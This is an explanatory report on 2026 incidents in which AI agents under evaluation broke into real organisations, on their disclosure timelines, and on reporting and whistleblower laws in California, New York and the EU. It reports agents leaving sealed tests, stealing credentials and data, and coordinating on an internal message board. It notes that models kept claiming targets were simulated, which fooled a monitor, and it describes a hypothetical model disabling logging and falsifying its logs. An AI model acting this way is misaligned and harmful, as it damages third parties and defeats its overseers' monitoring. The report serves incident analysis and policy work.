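A shared system would need tighter access than the CVE catalogue, because a public list of prompts that produce poison recipes would help people who want to poison someone. It could still share which products are affected, the kind of harm and whether the prompt was harmless, and send the prompt's exact wording only to the teams that have to fix the problem.

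## Attacks on real organisations found during AI evaluations

When an AI agent breaks into a company's computers during a test, it affects someone outside the test, unlike Marta's poison recipe, which stayed in her chat window until she decided whom to tell. The victim may not know about the break-in. The developer has to find out what its agent did and then tell the victim, which sometimes took months in 2026.

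These are the best-documented cases:

- Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests built by Irregular, an outside contractor. It later found a fourth incident.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one test.
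- OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.
- An unreleased OpenAI model got into a Medicare data portal run by the government agency Services Australia.

Google has also confirmed an incident during a test in May, but a comparison needs dates for discovery and notice as well.

Most of these tests were security exercises in which a model had to break into a practice target. Such a test is meant to produce an attack, but the attack becomes an incidental finding when the target turns out to be real.

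### Dates and delays

The dates for Anthropic come from its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and from a longer assessment it published in September (Anthropic, 2026). The dates for the British test come from AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), and those for Hugging Face come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The sources for Medicare are The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled on 23 November.

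| Incident | Date of the act | Who noticed first, and how | Developer or tester knew | Victim told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | April onwards | Anthropic, by searching old records | 24 July | 27 July, but one not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, while collecting records for an outside review | August or soon after | By 10 September | By 10 September |
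| AISI | 25–28 July | AISI's security team, from unusual data transfers | 28 July | GitHub, before 4 August | 4 August |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion itself | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | OpenAI, by reviewing past runs | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |

The delays below run from the first harmful act. Where a source gives only a month, the figure is a range or a limit.

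| Incident | From act to knowledge | From knowledge to notice | From act to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earliest of the three | 85–114 days | 3 days | 88–117 days |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | At least 182 days | At most 40 days | 182–252 days |
| AISI | 3 days | At most 7 days | At most 10 days |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 9 days |
| OpenAI and Medicare | At most 55 days | At least 29 days | 84 days |

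The correct Medicare total is 83 days, because OpenAI's email is dated in Australian time and the model got in on 18 June UTC, when it was already 19 June in eastern Australia.

In both of Anthropic's rows, most of the delay came before the company knew anything was wrong. The Medicare case is worse in one respect, because OpenAI had a written internal record of the incident for about a month before it told the victim.

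### How the incidents came to light

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during each run, though nobody had complained to it. It checked 141,006 runs for signs that a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. Six runs had led to a break-in, four of them at the same company. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

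The search missed at least one incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while collecting material for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate. The US congressman Greg Casar first asked Anthropic in August whether the three incidents were the only ones (Casar, 2026), and on 2 September he complained that it had not fully answered. Anthropic published the fourth incident within about a week of his complaint.

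After finding the fourth incident, but before publishing it, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing similar or worse. This is fairly reassuring, though the reviewer came from the same family of models as those under investigation.

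When a model reviews logs, the reasoning recorded in them can keep it from flagging actions it would otherwise flag. Anthropic found this when it tried one of its monitors on the old incidents. In the run by Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model had kept writing that its targets were simulated. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But in a run by an internal research model, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not remarked on the harm in its reasoning. Checking each log twice, with and without the reasoning, therefore seems sensible.

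AISI found its incident much faster because its security team was watching the network. An alert on the morning of 28 July led the team to a run in which an agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. AISI stopped all the related runs within an hour. It then reviewed all 122 runs and counted 19 harmful or unauthorised actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. A maintainer of the GitHub project had refused the code, so at least one person outside AISI could see that something was wrong, but probably not who was behind it.

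Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among their files. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke those credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

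### Why nobody noticed sooner

A security test can produce a score without anyone reading the log. In Anthropic's tests, the model had to retrieve a secret, called a flag, from another machine. A model that attacks a stranger's server and fails to find the flag gets the same score as one that gives up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's scoring program did not check whether an agent had solved a task in the intended way, so an agent that stole the answer could have scored as well as one that worked it out.

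Anthropic did monitor some high-risk tests as they ran. For the rest, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It does not give the size of the sample, but sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. If a company checks a random 1 per cent of runs, the chance of missing all six bad ones is

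0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94

or 94 per cent. Even checking one run in ten would miss all six slightly more often than not, and that assumes the reviewer recognises every bad run it sees.

A company that can't review everything could start with the tasks that models fail. OpenAI's agents had turned an internal software service into a message board, where they discussed their tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed. This pattern comes from one test, but AISI and Anthropic also report that their models looked for other targets when they could not complete a task as intended.

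Mistaken beliefs about network access made all this worse. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, and believed this itself, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. People who believe a test is isolated have little reason to search its logs for outside victims. OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents, but they could reach a shared service that was connected to the internet.

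AISI, by contrast, had deliberately allowed internet access so that its tests would resemble what a human attacker could do. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Its security team watched for unusual traffic in general, but nothing monitored the test itself as it ran.

Dividing the work between Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular, left further gaps. Either company could have checked the connection before the tests or read the network logs afterwards. Casar asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reading those logs, and by his account Anthropic did not address the question in its August reply. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a good attitude, but the contractor still knows its own network best, so the contract should name one person to check the connection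 and another to read the logs.

This matters beyond one contract because outside testing is common. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI.

### OpenAI's earlier warnings

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before its agents reached Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own reports give the dates:

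- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a security test. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July another alert led staff to discover that someone had taken control of the internal service. They took it offline that day and repaired it, and the security tests resumed on 7 July.

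The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, two weeks after the June alert. The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered that the agents were communicating.

The June decision is understandable, though it looks careless in hindsight. Staff expect a security test to produce suspicious activity, so "it's only the test" sounds like a complete explanation. In July they treated the problem as a software fault and reported the flaw to its maker the next day. That was correct but incomplete, and the agents that had exploited the flaw were soon running again. Microsoft's security team had similarly closed Shane Jones's report because it did not fit the kind of threat they handled.

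Outsiders have not fully examined these decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes all three warnings and the days when OpenAI discovered its role and told Hugging Face. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff responded to the early signs.

### What each organisation stopped and changed

OpenAI stopped the test that had led to the break-in and blocked anyone from running it again. By 23 July it had reported stopping all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. It also locked away copies of the models.

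OpenAI's new rules for alerts address the mistake of 27 June, when staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. It expects those staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

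OpenAI is also writing a procedure that specifies who can stop a run and who coordinates notifying affected parties. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI already knew the details of that incident when it improved the monitoring, so this is weak evidence of how the monitoring would perform in the next one.

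Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its search turned up the first suspicious transcripts. It also paused higher-risk training for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed internal and external cyber evaluations and most of the training, but some high-risk training environments remained paused.

During the pause Anthropic built a program that watches for a model trying to leave its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced security safeguards to follow a set of practices:

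- Keep the test off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Check that the task can be solved in the intended way.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

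The wording of the prompt matters because a false claim about the environment gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The published practices do not specify who should tell a victim, or how quickly, if all these precautions fail.

AISI ended the runs, cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models and began auditing past tests for similar behaviour. It now requires a reason for connecting a test to the internet and is introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also plans an independent review by METR. Anthropic has already signed an initial eight-week agreement with METR that gives investigators access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

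OpenAI did not promise to notify affected parties immediately and send them regular updates until after the Medicare case became public. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported the company's apology on 29 September. A week later, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told the affected parties much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

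OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

### Whether to tell the victim before the facts are clear

Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. This reason has some merit. A model's log can be misleading, and a company that receives a false report of a break-in may spend days investigating it. With 50 petabytes to search, OpenAI could also send so many trivial warnings that people stop reading them.

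The victim often has facts that the organisation running the evaluation lacks. On 20 July OpenAI knew only that its agents had collected some Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face could match those credentials, and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers, to what it had found in its own investigation. The two companies established the connection within a day, faster than OpenAI could have done from its own logs alone.

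Early notice is most valuable when the victim doesn't know about the attack. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI called. Services Australia had done nothing, and Kwon agreed, when it was suggested to him, that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Yet OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and didn't tell Services Australia for at least 29 days. It may have acted faster in July because Hugging Face was already investigating publicly.

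OpenAI says the model accessed non-public statistics but no personal health records, so the delay may have done little harm. But OpenAI could not have relied on that when the model first got in, and Services Australia had a right to check for itself.

A company whose own model has broken into another organisation can switch the model off, so it does not need to keep quiet to avoid alerting the intruder, as companies sometimes do after a break-in. Knowing who the intruder was also helps the victim, who must otherwise assume it was a criminal. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A security team would respond differently to an agent looking for test answers than to a thief who plans to sell what he stole.

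Anthropic's experience is a better argument for caution, but more about explaining incidents than about notifying victims. In July Anthropic said that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had thought they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs, which it had made while trying to disclose the incidents quickly. But the victims needed to know that a model had entered their systems and what it had taken, not what it had believed.

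A developer can therefore send a short first notice and keep investigating. Two facts are enough to justify one: the system was real and outside the test, and the model did more there than an ordinary visitor could. The notice should give:

- the time of the access, with the time zone;
- the accounts or systems involved;
- what the model appears to have done, and whether it has stopped;
- whether the developer still holds any of the victim's data;
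- the name and phone number of someone who can answer questions.

Developers can easily forget to protect the victim's data. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, the model obtained passwords and several hundred rows of a company's database, which may also be in the transcripts. Anthropic should keep those transcripts as evidence, but few people should be able to open them. Casar wanted Anthropic to release its logs so that outsiders could test its claims. Anthropic published one, lightly redacted, and withheld the others to protect the victims. Giving METR access to all the logs is a reasonable compromise.

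The developer also has to make sure its notice reaches somebody. OpenAI sent its email about Medicare to a publicly listed address, and staff saw it the next day. Anthropic had still not reached one of its three victims three days after it first tried. If nobody replies within a day, the developer should telephone, and then ask the country's cyber security agency to pass on the message. The victim may need to change its passwords before any legal deadline for reporting to a regulator.

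Publication can wait a little longer than private notice. Anthropic told the victims three days before it published and did not name them publicly. AISI published its report after working with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident a day after discovering its own role, then updated the announcement on 29 July and 26 August (OpenAI, 2026). This let it correct and expand the account without delaying the first warning.

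Other people testing the same model may need a private warning too. Anthropic knew by 24 July that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. The next day, in AISI's test, an agent running on Mythos 5 began acting against real people. Neither organisation's report mentions a warning from Anthropic to AISI between those dates. A warning might not have helped, because OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July had not led AISI to turn off internet access. But it would have been about the model AISI was testing, and sending it would have taken one email.

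## Incident reporting and staff protection laws in California, New York and the European Union

When AI agents broke into outside computers in 2026, their developers largely decided whom to tell and when. Some laws now require developers to report incidents to a government. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's reporting duty is older, but regulators could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. These duties are separate from the duty to report CSAM, and the two American ones cover much less than a tester might expect.

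### What California counts as an incident

California's *SB 53* applies to "frontier developers". According to the definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces, these are developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

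- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

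A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the things the statute lists, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

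Few of testers' accidental findings come close to this. The poison recipe Marta got from a stock list harmed nobody, and the statute excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form.

The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report is short. It gives the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later, so it can meet the deadline even if its investigation is unfinished.

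### Deception inside and outside a test

Of these triggers, only deception can apply before anyone has been hurt, so it is the most relevant to people who run tests.

Suppose a developer tests whether a model will tamper with the system that monitors it. The developer sets a task that the model can finish only by switching off its own logging. The model does so and then states that the logs are complete. The developer does not have to report this, because the test was designed to elicit that behaviour.

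A week later the same model is fixing bugs in a routine coding evaluation. It switches off the logging to hide a failed step and again reports that the logs are complete. Nobody designed this test to elicit deception, so the exception does not apply. If the behaviour also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer has 15 days to report it.

The phrase "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" makes an incidental finding more reportable than an intended one, even when the model did exactly the same thing. There are good reasons for this distinction. A duty to report every successful test would discourage developers from running difficult ones and would overwhelm the state office with results that the developers had set out to get. An artificial scenario may also have pushed the model into the behaviour, so deception in a routine task is better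 evidence of what the model does in ordinary use.

The state may still learn about the intended finding, because large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This is slower than an incident report, and the summary is probably less detailed.

The exception covers only "this behavior", so the purpose of the test matters. If a model falsifies its logs to mislead the developer during a test designed to elicit hacking, the exception should not cover the falsified logs. Open-ended red teaming is harder to classify, because a company could claim afterwards that it was designed to elicit anything that went wrong. Recording in advance which behaviour a test is meant to elicit would make it harder to claim this falsely.

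Developers also have a lot of discretion over what counts as "materially increased" risk, because the definition gives no measure of it. A model lying about one failed bug fix probably doesn't qualify, but a model repeatedly disabling its monitor while it has access to powerful hacking tools is much more likely to.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, including the words about deception, according to the bill text in the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*. But it gives developers much less time to report one. The Act's section on incidents, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), allows 72 hours from when they decide that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot extend the deadline by delaying its decision.

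The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines for these reports. Developers that have not signed the Code must still report under the Act, but they are not bound by the Code's deadlines.

| Law or code | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
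|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after deciding, or having reason to believe, that it occurred | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
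| RAISE Act | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days | The same |
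| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | The same |

The Code's deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" is enough to trigger the duty to report.

The EU's reporting triggers are much broader in most respects. Harm to one person is enough, and the Code explicitly includes mental health. If a signatory learned that its chatbot had probably contributed to a user's psychiatric crisis, as in some of the cases linked to ChatGPT, it might have to report within 15 days. California and New York would require a report only if the case met one of their narrower definitions.

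The Code is weaker on dangers that a developer catches in time. Signatories' reports include "near misses", situations that could have become serious incidents but did not, only when they seem connected to an actual incident. The model's deception about its logs might therefore be reportable in California but not in the EU.

The Code calls for more follow-up than either state's law. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and must keep its records for at least five years. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes that the Commission wants developers to start tracking relevant information before an incident occurs, because it is easily lost or overwritten. The Commission also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though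 the firm is not sure this will hold in practice.

### One break-in under each law

In the most serious of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, a model took passwords and data from an outside organisation. This probably isn't a critical safety incident under California law, though most people would call it serious.

Nobody stole the weights of Anthropic's model, and nobody was killed or injured. The list of catastrophic conduct includes a cyberattack without human oversight, but this one caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so a catastrophic risk does not seem to have materialised.

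The remaining possible ground for reporting is deception. A model that breaks into a stranger's server has not necessarily deceived its developer, particularly if it recorded its actions in a log the developer could read. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the model had hidden the attack from a monitor. Even then, the developer would have to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

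The result would be the same in New York for now, but the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the state's new office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could perhaps use this power to ask for reports of smaller break-ins. It should, because an agent attacking the wrong company is a warning a government would want before something worse happens.

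Under the EU Code, the developer would probably have five days to report the break-in. The Code specifically mentions cyberattacks and applies throughout a model's lifecycle, so it does not matter that the break-in happened during a test. The main doubt is whether the breach was "serious", a term the Code's glossary does not define for cybersecurity, but the theft of passwords is a good reason to think it was.

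Anthropic learned of its first incidents on 24 July, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 29 July, shortly before the EU's enforcement powers began. OpenAI had a record of the Medicare break-in by 12 August. If the breach was serious enough for a five-day deadline to apply, OpenAI's deadline was 17 August at the latest, more than three weeks before it emailed Services Australia.

These deadlines would not have shortened the longest delays, because they start only once the developer knows of an incident, and Anthropic's earliest known break-in went unnoticed for months. The American duties also fall on the frontier developer, not on a contractor such as Irregular or a government tester such as AISI. Agreements between the developer and these testers should therefore require them to tell the developer immediately what they find.

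None of these reporting duties requires the developer to tell the victim, such as a company its agent broke into. Other laws may require that notice, but the developer should tell the victim even if they don't, and should do so before reporting to the government.

### Penalties and tips

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer is "large" only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face these penalties.

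It may also be hard to discover that a company failed to report. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that compliance will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. That is a fair criticism. One version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal run by the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Outsiders can report only what they know about, so discovering unreported incidents depends heavily on staff being able to speak up.

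### The internal channel in California

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to give certain staff a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. These staff can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act.

The company must give the person who raised the concern monthly updates on its investigation and on what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors. It does not have to share a concern with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it.

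The monthly update is probably the most useful part of SB 53's reporting channel, because somebody has to keep answering the person who made the report. Shane Jones at Microsoft and the annotators at xAI had no such promise. But the developer could still reply "we are looking into it" every month for a year, and a quarterly report to directors is far too slow when an agent is inside someone else's network. Staff who find an intrusion should alert the security team first and use the SB 53 channel if the team does nothing.

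The second ground for using the channel extends to broken safety commitments. Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, and METR points out that SB 53 makes the commitments in it legally binding. If a company promises in its framework to investigate certain alerts and then ignores them, an employee can report this without having to show that a disaster was likely.

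### Who is protected

The Act protects only a "covered employee", which the definition reproduced by FindLaw limits to an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill protected any "employee", according to the CalMatters record.

This limit suits incidental findings poorly because the people who make them were often hired to do something else. A safety evaluator who finds falsified logs is protected, but an engineer who finds the same logs while checking captions probably isn't. A contract annotator is even less likely to qualify, since he may not be an employee.

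The company may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from taking a qualifying concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix it. It may not retaliate against her for doing so. If she sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and can order the company to pay her legal fees if she wins. The list of recipients does not include journalists or the public, so these rules would not protect a letter on LinkedIn like the one Jones published.

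Other employees in California can rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The workplace notice *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, encourages employees to report violations to a government agency, a manager or a colleague who can correct them. The law would help an employed annotator who thinks his company is illegally failing to report CSAM, but it is much less useful to someone who has found a harmful output that breaks no law.

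The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has no section on whistleblowers, judging by its list of headings, so staff in New York will have to rely on other employment law for protection.

### What EU whistleblower law adds

The EU protects a much wider group. The Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, explains that the Whistleblowing Directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees. The directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, though some countries may be slow to implement it. According to AIWI, the protection against retaliation applies to people whose contracts come under EU law.

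| Who makes the finding | SB 53 | EU Directive, if the contract comes under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who assesses catastrophic risks | Protected | Protected |
| Employee with another job | Probably not, though the general law may help | Protected |
| Annotator on a contract | Apparently not | Protected |
| Evaluator at an outside supplier | Apparently not | Protected |
| Researcher with no working relationship | Not protected | Not protected as a worker |

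The protection covers only people who report breaches of EU law through appropriate channels, so an annotator in Dublin who posts an ugly but lawful picture online can't count on it.

One such channel is the AI Office's reporting tool. People with a professional connection to a developer can anonymously submit reports in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office has promised to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It aims to report back on any action within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. SB 53's monthly updates come sooner, but from the company under suspicion instead of a regulator.

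Someone like Marta, who has no working relationship with the developer, can use a separate complaint tool. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the tool is open to people and businesses reporting alleged breaches by providers of AI systems the office supervises. Under the Code, signatories should also tell users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents.

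### Policies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are subject to much the same legal minimum, though their own policies on raising concerns may add to it. All three almost certainly count as large frontier developers, so each must offer the anonymous channel to its covered employees. They have also signed the EU Code, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Microsoft has signed it too, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitments on incidents and staff.

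That chapter lists several signs that a company takes risk seriously. For example, the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, such as by posting it on its website. It also does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks and has reasonable grounds to believe it. The list joins its items with "and/or", so a signatory may not have to do all of them, and it is unclear whether a signatory must publish its policy.

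The list also includes anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and evidence that the company acts on reports. Publishing such results would be more informative than publishing a well-written policy, because a company can promise prompt investigations in a policy and then not carry them out.

This legal minimum covers the gravest findings, such as a model that evades its developer's control, and failures to follow a company's own safety framework, but it leaves out much of what testers find. The testers who thought a version of GPT-4o was too flattering would have struggled to describe a specific danger threatening more than 50 people, and the pictures Jones found in Copilot Designer are even further from the definition. For findings like these, staff depend on what the company's own policy adds to the law. Before relying on a policy, they should check whether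 it covers ordinary harmful outputs, whether contractors can use it, and who has to reply to reports.

Protection also depends on where a researcher works. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where California's employment law probably does not apply and EU law no longer does. A researcher there on a British contract would have to rely on British whistleblower law and any protections Google promises.

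### Enforcement and the first official figures

EU regulators seem likely to start gently. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" with the developer, and that these talks may intensify now that the Office has formal powers. This approach makes sense for a company that is unsure whether a breach was serious, but much less sense for one that knew it was serious and didn't report it.

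The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a yearly report on the critical safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027. Starting on the same date, the attorney general must publish a separate yearly report on disclosures from covered employees. New York's first report is due in 2028.

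Until then, outsiders can't easily find out how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The yearly summary will be anonymous and combine all the incidents, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. If there were only two or three incidents, it may contain little more than the number. The summary could also show zero incidents despite the break-ins of 2026, since most of them probably did not meet the definition.
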